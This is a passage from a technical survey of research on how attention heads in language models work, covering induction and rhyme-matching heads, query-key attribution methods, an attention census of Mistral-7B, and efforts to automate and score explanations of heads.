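| Stated colour | Effect on the concordance heads' score | Effect on the discordance heads' score |
|---|---|---|
| yellow | raises it | lowers it |
| red | lowers it | raises it |

When a concordance head attends to "banana", its OV circuit writes a feature for plausible properties of things, which leads to "Yes". A discordance head writes a feature for discordant statements, which leads to "No". Here the attention score is the result of the check, so freezing the attention pattern would hide the main step of the computation.

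Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads, while the prompt still contained "yellow". The concordance heads then attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of even one head could reverse an answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a statement has to pass several checks to be accepted as true, but is rejected if it fails one.

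The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". A query-side feature at "23" for numbers separated by an interval of 5 interacted with the second number, raising the concordance heads' score for 5 and lowering it for 6. Again, there was no clear sign that the model first worked out the correct total. The eigenvalues of W_QK partly support this account, since they are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. As with the eigenvalue test for induction, this shows a tendency over many features and doesn't establish which properties the heads can check.

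### A head that matches rhymes

The clearest example of approximate induction comes from Luger and colleagues, who found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends strongly from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not appeared before, so literal induction cannot explain this. The head also performed literal induction elsewhere in the same text, attending from "'m" in "I'm" to the token that followed an earlier "I'm".

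The two circuits of the head can be read separately:

| Circuit | Side | Literal induction | The rhyme head |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK | query | current token is A | "ea" sound at the end of a line |
| QK | key | token after A | line break after an "ee" sound |
| OV | read from the attended token | current token is B | current token is a line break |
| OV | written | say B | say a line break |

Only the QK circuit is approximate. Once the head attends to the line break, it copies the line break exactly, as a literal induction head would. Olsson and colleagues could only propose that induction heads apply the same mechanism to more abstract features, and this head is a direct example. It is also a narrower case of their rule, [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], because only A differs from its earlier counterpart here, while the rule allows both tokens to differ.

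Translation requires B to change as well. The concept-copying heads suggest how that could happen without a complicated OV circuit, since a head can copy a meaning and later layers can then put it into the right language. This would fit the translation head's low copying score, which counts only direct effects on the attended token. Nobody has traced the features in that head, so this remains a guess.

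Luger and colleagues found other induction heads that match words across languages, pairs of opposites, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first items of different lists. Heads in early layers often copied literally, while looser matching appeared in the middle layers, where more processed features are available. Their induction score, which measures attention to the token after an exact earlier copy, does not track this looser matching.

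### Choosing between earlier copies

A match on the current token alone also fails when that token has had several successors. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then ends "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an early induction head attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco", while a later one attended more to "Antonio".

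To study this without cues from English, the researchers made chunks by arranging the same random tokens in several fixed orders, then repeated the chunks in shuffled order. With the tokens a, b and c, one chunk might be b, c, a and another c, b, a, so a follows c in the first and b follows c in the second. To predict what follows c, the model has to use what came before c. In all the models tested, some induction heads in later layers learned, as the text went on, to attend to successors from earlier copies of the current chunk. Heads in earlier layers did not. When the researchers set the outputs of all induction heads to zero, the performance of the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. Removing the same number of other heads did little damage.

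The extra information seems to come from so-called context-matching heads. A simple classifier could tell from the outputs of such heads, with over 90 per cent accuracy, whether two successive chunks were of the same type. One of these heads looked like an ordinary previous-token head. When it was removed, a later induction head still attended mostly to successors but almost completely lost the ability to choose the right ones. If the removed head had passed on only the preceding token's identity, the induction head should have stopped finding successors at all. The removed head must therefore help to supply context, while other components probably supply enough of the previous token's identity for the basic match to work.

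### Finding a feature without a dictionary

QK attribution depends on the quality of the autoencoder's dictionary. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* avoids a dictionary by asking how queries and keys vary together when a chosen property matches. For each query q, one collects a key k⁺ that has the same value of the property and a key k⁻ that has a different value, with everything else held as constant as possible. The method then averages the products of their entries and subtracts:

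ΔC = average of q k⁺ᵀ − average of q k⁻ᵀ

Suppose each query and each key has two numbers, one encoding colour (1 for red, −1 for blue) and the other encoding shape. The product of the two colour numbers is 1 if the colours match and −1 if they differ. The products that involve shape have the same average in both groups. Subtracting the average products for differing colours from those for matching colours therefore leaves a table with 2 in the colour entry and 0 elsewhere. The table's rank, the number of independent directions it uses, is 1. For real heads, a standard matrix decomposition finds these directions, and the method counts how many are needed to account for 99 per cent of the table's squared size.

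In a small trained head whose true features were known, the method found the correct ranks as long as the query and key vectors had enough dimensions for all the features. With too few dimensions, the head represented several features along shared directions, and the method could not separate them.

The paper then applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Given a list and a category, some heads attend to the items in that category. For fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, the query and key matched along one direction per category. Together, these directions span a five-dimensional space. Swapping the parts of two items' keys that lie in this space, such as a fruit's and an animal's, moved attention from one item to the other far more than a swap in a random five-dimensional space. Some attention did not move, so the heads must use other information too.

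Another experiment concerned prompts such as "the hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z", followed by a question about where the jam is. A head might find the box by the word "jam", much as an induction head would, or by remembering that jam was second in the list. Both turned out to contribute:

| What matches | Independent directions | Effect of exchanging it between two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| place in the list | usually 2 or 3 | moves some attention |
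| identity of the object | usually 9 or 10 | moves some attention |
| both | | moves most of the attention |

The method can also divide each score into parts due to place and identity, plus an unexplained remainder. In one example, part of the head's score for one wrong box came from the box's place, and part of its score for another wrong box came from the box's object. These errors would be hard to see after the softmax. Reporting the remainder is useful because a list of attributions can look complete when it includes only the largest terms. But researchers have to decide which property to test before they start. The method would be good for confirming that a head matches rhymes, for example, but it probably would not have led anyone to suspect that it does.

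### Rules in place of examples

The two methods above explain particular scores or test a particular property. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to predict what a head will do on any text. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 small and tried to describe when each output feature is active.

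The same bracketed term in the score formula shows which query features attend to which key features, and a similar product through W_V shows which key features raise the output feature. Combining the two gives rules such as "If … then", where the output feature is active at "then" when "If" came earlier. To limit the search, the researchers took the 100 most relevant key features and the 100 best query features for each, giving 10,000 candidate pairs, and ranked the pairs by their weights or by their effect on a small sample of text.

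About 100 such rules were enough to describe a majority of the features well. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules still described them less well. The test was also fairly easy, because it only measured whether the rules could distinguish the 100 texts that activated a feature most strongly from 100 that did not activate it at all. It left out texts that activated the feature less strongly.

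Friedman and colleagues also found distractors, which are tokens whose presence weakens a feature. For example, one feature is active at the "com" of a web address when "://" came before it, but it weakens if the text also contains "twitter", which draws attention away from "://". Most features with a simple rule had at least one distractor, although only 5 to 25 per cent of the texts that fitted the rule contained one. When the researchers added one to four copies of a distractor to the start of a text, the feature weakened with each copy. Another feature became stronger the more often the word "games" occurred, which suggests that its head spreads attention over all the copies and in effect counts them.

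A list of strongly activating examples would rarely reveal an absence rule, because the distractor is missing from all of them. Rules are therefore better than attributions for the first test of a theory, which is predicting behaviour on new text. But Friedman and colleagues assume that a single pair of features decides each match. The head in the Aunt Mary Sue prompt adds up several pairs, and a rule that treats them separately would miss cases where only the total is high enough.

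### Attention as part of a larger circuit

Once researchers can explain attention, they can include it in a circuit graph. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the French prompt "Le contraire de 'petit' est" with "grand". The original graph for this prompt had an edge from the concept of smallness to the concept of largeness, but did not show what reversed the meaning. Kamath and colleagues traced this edge to a limited set of heads that respond to "opposite" features in the query and "adjective" features in the key. When they suppressed the "opposite" features, the model began to predict synonyms of "petit", such as "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

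*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) examined how a model with sparser attention produces the opposite of "large". Five pairs of keys and queries in late layers carried 80 per cent of the influence from "large" to the answer "small". The paper describes its results as consistent with those of Kamath and colleagues, but they agree only loosely. In the paper's graph, the "opposite" features acted mainly on the keys, while features for bracketed tokens dominated the queries. The two models seem to use the same information but combine it differently.

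Other researchers replace the attention layer with parts that are easier to interpret. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse substitute called Lorsa and found cleaner, more specialised versions of induction heads in it. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that use Lorsa units as nodes and list the query and key features that contribute most to each unit's attention, so anyone can now trace a chain of causes through an attention layer in a public model. But Luger and colleagues point out that each Lorsa unit writes in only one direction, so a head that copies many different tokens becomes many units, even if copying is really a single behaviour.

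### What a list of feature pairs leaves out

QK attribution explains attention scores, so it leaves out how positions compete in the softmax. Kamath and colleagues can compute the query-key feature pairs for every competing position, including pairs that lower a score, but they have to search for the important pairs by hand.

*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) explains the attention weight itself. Its method, ACC++, divides the input to a head into signals. Each signal is what one earlier component writes along one direction that the QK circuit reads. ACC++ estimates a signal's effect on the final weight by summing gradients as it scales the signal from zero to full size, which should help where the softmax is saturated and a single gradient is close to zero. It then removes the most important signals until the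 weight falls below a threshold. Signals at other positions count too, because changing one changes every weight. In the vast majority of cases, the signals behind a head's attention lay along a single direction.

Position is another gap, because rotary encoding makes the strength of a feature pair depend on the distance between the two tokens. ACC++ includes the rotary encoding's rotation in its formula for the score. Kamath and colleagues note that their method can be extended to include it too, but none of their cases shows how much of the attention was due to distance.

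The dictionary adds uncertainty because whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct goes into error terms, which have no readable description, as in the multiple-choice case. ACC++ and contrastive covariances avoid this reconstruction error because they work directly with the model's own vectors, but someone still has to interpret the directions they find.

Interventions on attention can also mislead, because other heads may compensate. This is probably why Kamath and colleagues had to change so many heads in the Aunt Sally experiment. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts to. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they could get the same effect by changing fewer than half as many. So if changing one head's keys doesn't change the prediction, that is weak evidence against the proposed match.

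An explanation that is correct for one prompt may fail for another with the same meaning. Franco and colleagues traced circuits for sentences such as "Daniel and Kelly went to the shop, and Kelly gave a book to", where the answer is "Daniel". They generated 3,000 prompts from 15 wordings, with the two names in either order. None of their three models had a single circuit for the task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two families according to the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they depended mainly on the wording. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuits did not divide clearly by name order or wording, and even those for prompts built from the same template were hardly more alike than those for prompts chosen at random.

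## Evidence from whole heads across ordinary text

Researchers chose prompts such as the ones about Aunt Sally and the banana because they show a behaviour clearly. These prompts can't show how much of what a head does is explained by the resulting theory. To find that out, researchers have to look at everything the head attends to in text that nobody picked to show the behaviour.

### A census of one model's attention

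Oskin did this in his November 2026 census of Mistral-7B, recording where each head attended from 102,400 positions in 100 passages of fiction, each 2,048 tokens long. He first set aside attention to sinks, which he defined broadly: the start marker, the first 64 positions of a passage, line breaks, and any token that took more than 5 per cent of the passage's attention. He then sorted the rest into twelve operations, mostly by where the attended token stood in relation to the current one. This table merges some of them:

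| Where the attention goes | Share of attention outside sinks |
|---|---|
| the current token itself | 7.2% |
| the previous token | 8.1% |
| tokens 2 to 8 back | 18.1% |
| tokens 9 to 64 back | 19.1% |
| content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| sentence starts, numbers, formatting, matching quotes and brackets | 5.8% |
| the token after the last occurrence of the current token | 1.7% |
| the same, but matched on a vector from a middle layer | 1.7% |
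| an earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |
| none of the twelve: function words and punctuation 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |

Literal induction accounts for 1.7 per cent of attention outside sinks. Matching on a mid-layer vector, which could pick up looser similarities, adds as much again. Both figures count only the last occurrence of the current token. A head that uses the first occurrence, as one of Saanum and Schulz's heads did, would be counted in another row, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

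Most of the other rows describe how far away a head attends, but not why. For 490 heads, nearly half of the total, the largest operation is attending to distant content words. That label doesn't predict which of several hundred content words a head will attend to, so it mainly identifies heads that still lack a theory.

Few heads specialise. In the median head, the largest operation has a 23 per cent share, and Oskin classes just one head as nearly pure. These results depend partly on how broad the categories are. When he merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure local heads. He suggests that earlier studies found cleaner specialists because they used broader labels.

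Sinks received 60 per cent of attention overall. Their share was lowest in layers 0 and 13, at 35 to 39 per cent, and highest in layer 2, at 84 per cent. The median head put at least 90 per cent of its attention on sinks at only 3.8 per cent of positions, so heads often divide their attention between a sink and something else rather than being inactive 60 per cent of the time. The broad definition of a sink also covers some useful attention. For example, a head that attends from one line break to another to keep track of line length would be counted as attending to a sink.

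### Why a small share can have a large effect

The 1.7 per cent is an average over all heads and positions, and few heads do induction. The average would be about the same if 17 of the 1,024 heads put all their attention outside sinks on induction targets and the others put none there. The real distribution is less extreme but still very uneven. One head in layer 18 puts 51 per cent of its attention outside sinks on tokens that follow an earlier copy of the current token, and another head in the same layer puts 31 per cent there.

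The amount of attention is also a poor guide to what it contributes to a prediction. Oskin started with a simple next-token predictor that uses only the words of the text. He then added a rule based on where 16 heads attended, and measured how much more often the predictor's top guess agreed with Mistral's. He repeated this for heads with different main operations:

| Rule added to the predictor | Gain in agreement, in percentage points |
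|---|---|
| based on heads attending to the current token, the previous token or tokens 9 to 16 back | at most 0.08 |
| copy what followed the latest occurrence of the current token | 0.59 to 0.74 |
| copy what followed the occurrence chosen by the best method that uses only the text | 0.96 |
| copy what followed the occurrence that 16 "reader heads" attend to | 1.56 to 1.60 |

The reader heads, in the middle and later layers, look up earlier occurrences of the current token. Their attention provides some information about the model's next word that the simple rules don't capture, although their operations make up a small share of the total.

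Local attention can still be important. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, even though those provide almost no direct information about the next word. The 1.6 points don't measure what the reader heads contribute, because Oskin removed no heads and his rule did the copying outside the model. Some reader heads attend mainly to the earlier copy itself, and the vector there can't contain the word that came next. Crosbie and Shutova's ablations are better evidence that a few heads can matter a lot, because removing 1 per cent of a model's heads did serious damage.

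### Longer matches draw more attention

The census also compared the induction rule with a stricter version that requires a longer match. Suppose a novel contains "the old man said" and "a young man sat", and later reaches "the old man" again. At this last "man", the earlier "said" follows three matching tokens, while "sat" follows only one. The basic circuit would treat "said" and "sat" alike.

Oskin compared the attention on such tokens with each head's average attention at the same distance. A value of 1 means no preference:

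| Length of the match | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 1.7 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Head 0 in layer 18 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 |
| Head 2 in layer 18 | 15.9 | 79.7 | 86.1 |

Of the 107 heads that at least tripled their attention after a one-token match, 101 increased it by at least another 50% when the match was longer. The three-token window that Redwood Research found in a tiny model therefore seems to apply to a much larger model on ordinary prose too.

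Exact matching, however long, doesn't fully explain which earlier occurrence the heads select. In about a tenth of the cases where the reader heads' rule applied, it gave the right word and a rule that picks the longest match did not. In roughly 80 per cent of those cases, the occurrence the heads selected shared no preceding tokens with the current text. Oskin points out that these cases were bound to have little overlap, because they are the ones where the longest match failed. He says the selected occurrence was typically in the same scene or about the same person or thing. For example, the heads completed "said the" from "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier.

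### One head with three jobs

A census measures the coverage of categories chosen in advance. Luger and colleagues instead used HeadVis to examine single heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad sample of text and try to find out what each one did. Besides the rhyme head, they studied three others, and each theory ran into a different difficulty.

One of these heads joins the two tokens of a year, but researchers already had a theory about a different behavior of this head. They had found that it attends from one line break to a previous one and, with help from character-counting heads in the layer below, computes the length of the current line. Researchers discovered that it also handles years, and the pieces of long words such as "interpretability", only when they examined it on ordinary text.

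These might have been one behaviour under three descriptions. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs at pairs of tokens where it wrote a large vector, and plotted each set along the few directions in which it varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. Luger and colleagues treat such plots as hints, because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect attention. A stronger test would split the head into three simpler heads, one per behaviour, and check whether together they reproduce the original.

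There is no obvious reason for an attention head to have only one function. Its output can point in many directions, so later layers can distinguish output about years from output about line breaks. A single MLP neuron always writes along the same direction, so later layers need other neurons to determine which of its meanings applies.

Under the year rule, the head attends strongly only for years up to 1986, so the natural guess that it does so for every year from 1000 to 1999 is right for 987 years and wrong for 13. Someone who tested 50 of these years at random would have about an even chance of finding no exception. But 1987 to 1999 may well be among the years that modern text mentions most, so a rule that is right in 98.7 per cent of possible cases can be right in a much smaller share of the cases that actually occur.

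### A theory that is too loose to test

Luger and colleagues also studied the head that picks out the correct option in multiple-choice questions. None of the ordinary texts in which it attended most strongly was a multiple-choice question, although the head had looked like a specialist in answering them. The kind of plot that had separated the line-length head's jobs showed one continuous cloud of points for this head.

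In QK attributions for a piece of code that classifies sentiment and for a dialogue between two speakers, the matching features are entirely different from those in the multiple-choice case, but they also seem to mark content that the model is about to repeat. The OV circuit copies the attended content in every case.

The head's weights give some support to the idea that it does a single job. Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and found that it ended up near features for other kinds of relevant content, although these are almost perpendicular to it in the residual stream. When they did the same with a year feature in the line-length head, the nearby features were all about years.

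Their best guess is that this head has one job, but they aren't fully convinced and say they lack a hypothesis crisp enough to validate. "It attends to relevant content that the model is about to repeat" fits every example they examined. It would probably also fit most examples of useful attention in any head, because a reader who knows where a head attended can usually find some way that token was relevant. A testable version would have to identify the relevant tokens *before* anyone looks at the attention. One could fix the list of neighbouring features and then check on new text whether the head attends wherever they are active, even if nobody can yet sum up the list in words.

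### The city that does not belong

The third head attends mostly between places, people and teams. It attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets", even though he is best known as a Net. Luger and colleagues guessed that the head attends to the item that doesn't fit, and wrote sentences to test this. In these, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid, and from "Europe" to Zambia, the one country in the list outside Europe.

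They then generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are in the same country when one of them is foreign. In 98 per cent of these sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Choosing a city at random would pick the foreign one 20 per cent of the time.

To see how this happens, Luger and colleagues measured how well each country's query lined up with the keys of various cities, on a scale from −1 to 1, after subtracting the averages. The mean was −0.47 for a country's own cities and 0.01 for foreign ones. So the head lowers the scores of domestic cities rather than raising those of foreign ones, and the softmax shifts attention to whatever is left. For example, if four domestic cities each scored −2 and one foreign city scored 0, the foreign city would get 65 per cent of the attention that goes to the five. In the residual stream,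 a country and its own cities are positively related, with a mean of 0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign.

This rule is precise, comes with a mechanism, and passed a controlled test, but it explained only part of what the head did on ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places. In others, the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues say they would have to examine many others more closely to tell whether they fit the rule.

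The rule partly explains the text about the trip to Zambia, in which "Ivory Coast" attends to an unremarkable "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" or its capital, Lusaka, nearly eliminated the attention. But the median attention for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, far below the 0.87 for "Ivory Coast". A mismatch explains why the attention isn't close to zero, but not why one mismatched country attends three times as strongly as another. The direction is also reversed from the test sentences, where a country attends to a city that doesn't fit. Here the country itself doesn't fit, and it attends to a token linked with the rest of the passage.

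### From a guess to a count of exceptions

These cases suggest a method in which researchers browse a head's attention on ordinary text, guess a rule, and test it on controlled inputs where only the supposed cause changes. They then count how often the rule fails on ordinary text. Each step can catch something the others miss. Browsing revealed the line-length head's other functions, and the sweep through every year found the cutoff at 1986. Only the return to ordinary text showed how much the rule about cities leaves out.

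The guess has to be specific enough to exclude some attention patterns, and the theory of the answer-selection head is not. A test should count how often the rule predicted the head's strong attention, and how often the head attends strongly when the rule predicts it will. A rule like "attends between places" might do well on the first count and badly on the second. Luger and colleagues had no such count for the cities head on ordinary text, so the 98 per cent applies to one kind of sentence and doesn't measure coverage.

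Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced versions of HeadVis for 37 public models with more than 36,000 heads in total. Users can browse the heads by sorting them on measures such as average attention to induction targets. In the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B, sorting this way led to a head that helps to repeat the beetle name "Glenea anticepunctata". But sorting by a known measure tends to turn up known kinds of head. HeadVis also analyzes only one pair of tokens at a time. Luger and colleagues point out that analyzing single pairs hides priority rules such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B", which a head could follow just by giving A a higher score.

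### Automating the search for patterns

Nobody can browse 36,000 heads by hand, so several groups have tried to automate parts of this work. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treated attention patterns as pictures. They collected 72 million patterns from StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, while the models filled gaps in Java programs. They hid half of each picture and trained a vision model to restore the hidden half. They then used the vision model's internal summaries to group each head's patterns separately, with about 110,000 patterns per head.

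Some heads produced only a few groups of patterns and others a wide variety, especially in the later layers of the 7-billion-parameter model. This fits with heads having several jobs, but the number of groups isn't a count of jobs, since similar square-shaped patterns at different scales ended up in different groups. A pattern's shape also doesn't identify the rule that produced it. Katzy and colleagues compare one group, in which attention is strongest on the preceding few tokens, to an induction head, but a head that simply attends to recent tokens could produce the same pattern.

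The groups do carry some information about what the model is doing. A classifier given the group that each head's pattern fell into predicted whether StarCoder2's completion was correct with 55 to 70 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. Switching off some of the heads that mattered most to this classifier improved the completions. The largest improvement was in predicting line ends, where the model had originally got half of 2,000 tests right and gained a net 271 correct answers. Switching off several hundred heads made every originally correct answer wrong.

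None of this provides a theory of a head, because the vision model predicts the hidden half of a picture from the visible half, without using the text. Katzy and colleagues present their method as a low-compute way to find heads worth studying in detail, and say that it does not explain them.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, uses a different signal. Take a head's output at one position in many texts, and let p_i be the share of its squared size that lies along direction i. The participation ratio is

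PR = exp(−sum over i of p_i ln p_i)

The ratio is 1 for a head that always writes along one direction and 10 for a head that spreads its output evenly over ten directions. Xu adds up this ratio over training to rank heads by how much their output depends on the text. Xu then checks the heads for six known patterns, including induction and attention to the previous token, removes the candidates, and compares the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers.

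In a model with 124 million parameters, removing the top six heads cut accuracy on an induction task from 16.1 to 0.85 per cent, while removing random heads reduced it to 10.6 per cent. Three of the six were induction heads and three were previous-token heads. Xu reports that a group of three to six induction heads is necessary in every model tested. The evidence is weak for some larger models. OLMo 1B, for example, got only 1 per cent of the test items right with all its heads in place, so removing heads could not lower its accuracy much.

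The ranking can also miss heads that matter. Xu trained the same small model from six random starting points to recall a code word. In one of the resulting models, removing the four heads that the ranking had picked reduced accuracy from 53 to 27 per cent. Removing four others, which the ranking had picked in a different model, reduced it to 25 per cent.

Xu estimated the share of heads that do identifiable specialised work by taking roughly the top fifth of heads in each model and counting how many fit one of the six patterns. Nearly all of them did, so the result, 17 to 19 per cent in models of very different sizes, could hardly have been much higher or lower. In a separate count, the share of heads whose attention to induction targets exceeded random levels ranged from 5 to 27 per cent in models with about a billion active parameters.

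### Scoring written theories

Researchers can score a written theory on text that wasn't used to write it. They have begun to do this for theories written as English descriptions, rules and programs, but the scores measure different things.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, generated descriptions of heads from their weights, and human judges found the descriptions plausible for most heads. A plausible description can still be inaccurate. For example, "joins up years from 1000 to 1999" is a plausible description of a head that stops at 1986.

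A prediction test is harder. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, began by splitting the QK matrix of each head into pairs of directions:

W_QK = sum over i of λ_i q_i k_iᵀ

A pair of directions q_i and k_i adds to the attention score when the current token aligns with q_i and the earlier token aligns with k_i, and λ_i sets how much it adds. A language model wrote a description of each of the three strongest directions of each type in every head of Llama 3.2-1B. A test then measured how well each description predicted which texts would activate its direction.

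This allows one head to have several descriptions. One head in layer 11 has a pair of directions, with a query direction for words about festivals and a key direction for months, holidays and seasonal events. They scored 0.96 and 1.00 out of 1. The head attends from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", and setting the λ for this pair of directions to zero damaged that attention. Another pair in the same head responds to places and origins, as in "from" followed by a location.

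Many other directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues also warn against reading much into the high scores, because the same procedure can produce plausible descriptions of random directions. Each score applies to only one side of one pair. A head's attention depends on the sum of all the pairs, so even accurate descriptions of the top three pairs could predict its attention badly.

The choice of test texts matters as well. He and colleagues had GPT-4o explain each unit of their attention substitute from eight texts that activated it strongly, then predict the unit's behaviour on four more such texts and four random ones. Without the random texts, a far too broad explanation could score well. Friedman and colleagues also used both kinds of text to test their rules, but they scored the features in a head's output, not the attention itself.

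Hayes and colleagues' programs come closest to a direct test, because each one predicts a whole attention pattern from the text. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote most of them from a summary of the strongest 2.5 per cent of a head's attention weights. It could then revise each program once, after seeing where the program did best and worst. The 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, cost about $150 in total.

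The guesses were often poor. For 95.8 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 per cent in TinyLlama, the best program in the library was one written for a *different* head:

| Model | Average overlap, program written for the head | Average overlap, best program in the library |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.28 | 0.67 |

These figures come from an appendix, and the averages for the best programs are lower than the 0.69 and 0.74 in the main text. In both sets of figures, writing a rule for a head based on its strongest attention worked worse than trying out hundreds of rules written for other heads.

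Attention sinks explain part of the high scores. Suppose a head puts 85 per cent of its attention on the first token and divides the rest among tokens that matter. A program that always predicts full attention to the first token would score 0.85/1.15, or about 0.74, and would miss everything the head does with content. A fairer score would leave out sinks, as Oskin's census did, or weight each token by how much information the head takes from it.

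Hayes and colleagues could replace 30 to 40 per cent of heads with programs without much loss on six question-answering benchmarks. This result has the same weakness as the one on perplexity, because deleting the same heads did about equally well, up to about half the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. They show more convincingly that the kind of program matters. When they gave heads programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by more than 1,000 per cent by the time they had replaced 5 to 10 per cent of the heads.

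Another approach derives the program from the model's computation, so the program should describe the mechanism as well as the pattern. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) does this automatically, using a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. So far it has worked for small models trained on formal problems, which are much tidier than the mix of years, long words and line breaks that a head can deal with in ordinary text.

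Language models can also run the whole cycle of guessing and testing. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) instructs an agent to propose a falsifiable hypothesis that specifies what a component computes, which tokens it works on and what it contributes later. If tests refute the hypothesis, the agent has to explain why the hypothesis failed before proposing another.

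*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes such an agent studying a head that earlier researchers named a "name mover". The prompts describe one person giving something to another. The agent found that the head attended from the final "to" to the recipient's name with weights of 0.81 to 0.87, and strongly raised the probability of that name. This agrees with the published account, but the language model may have been trained on that account, so the agreement is weak evidence that the agent can discover anything new. The prompts also all have the same form. If the agent had studied the line-length head only on text with line breaks, it could also have reached the published answer while missing that head's other two jobs.
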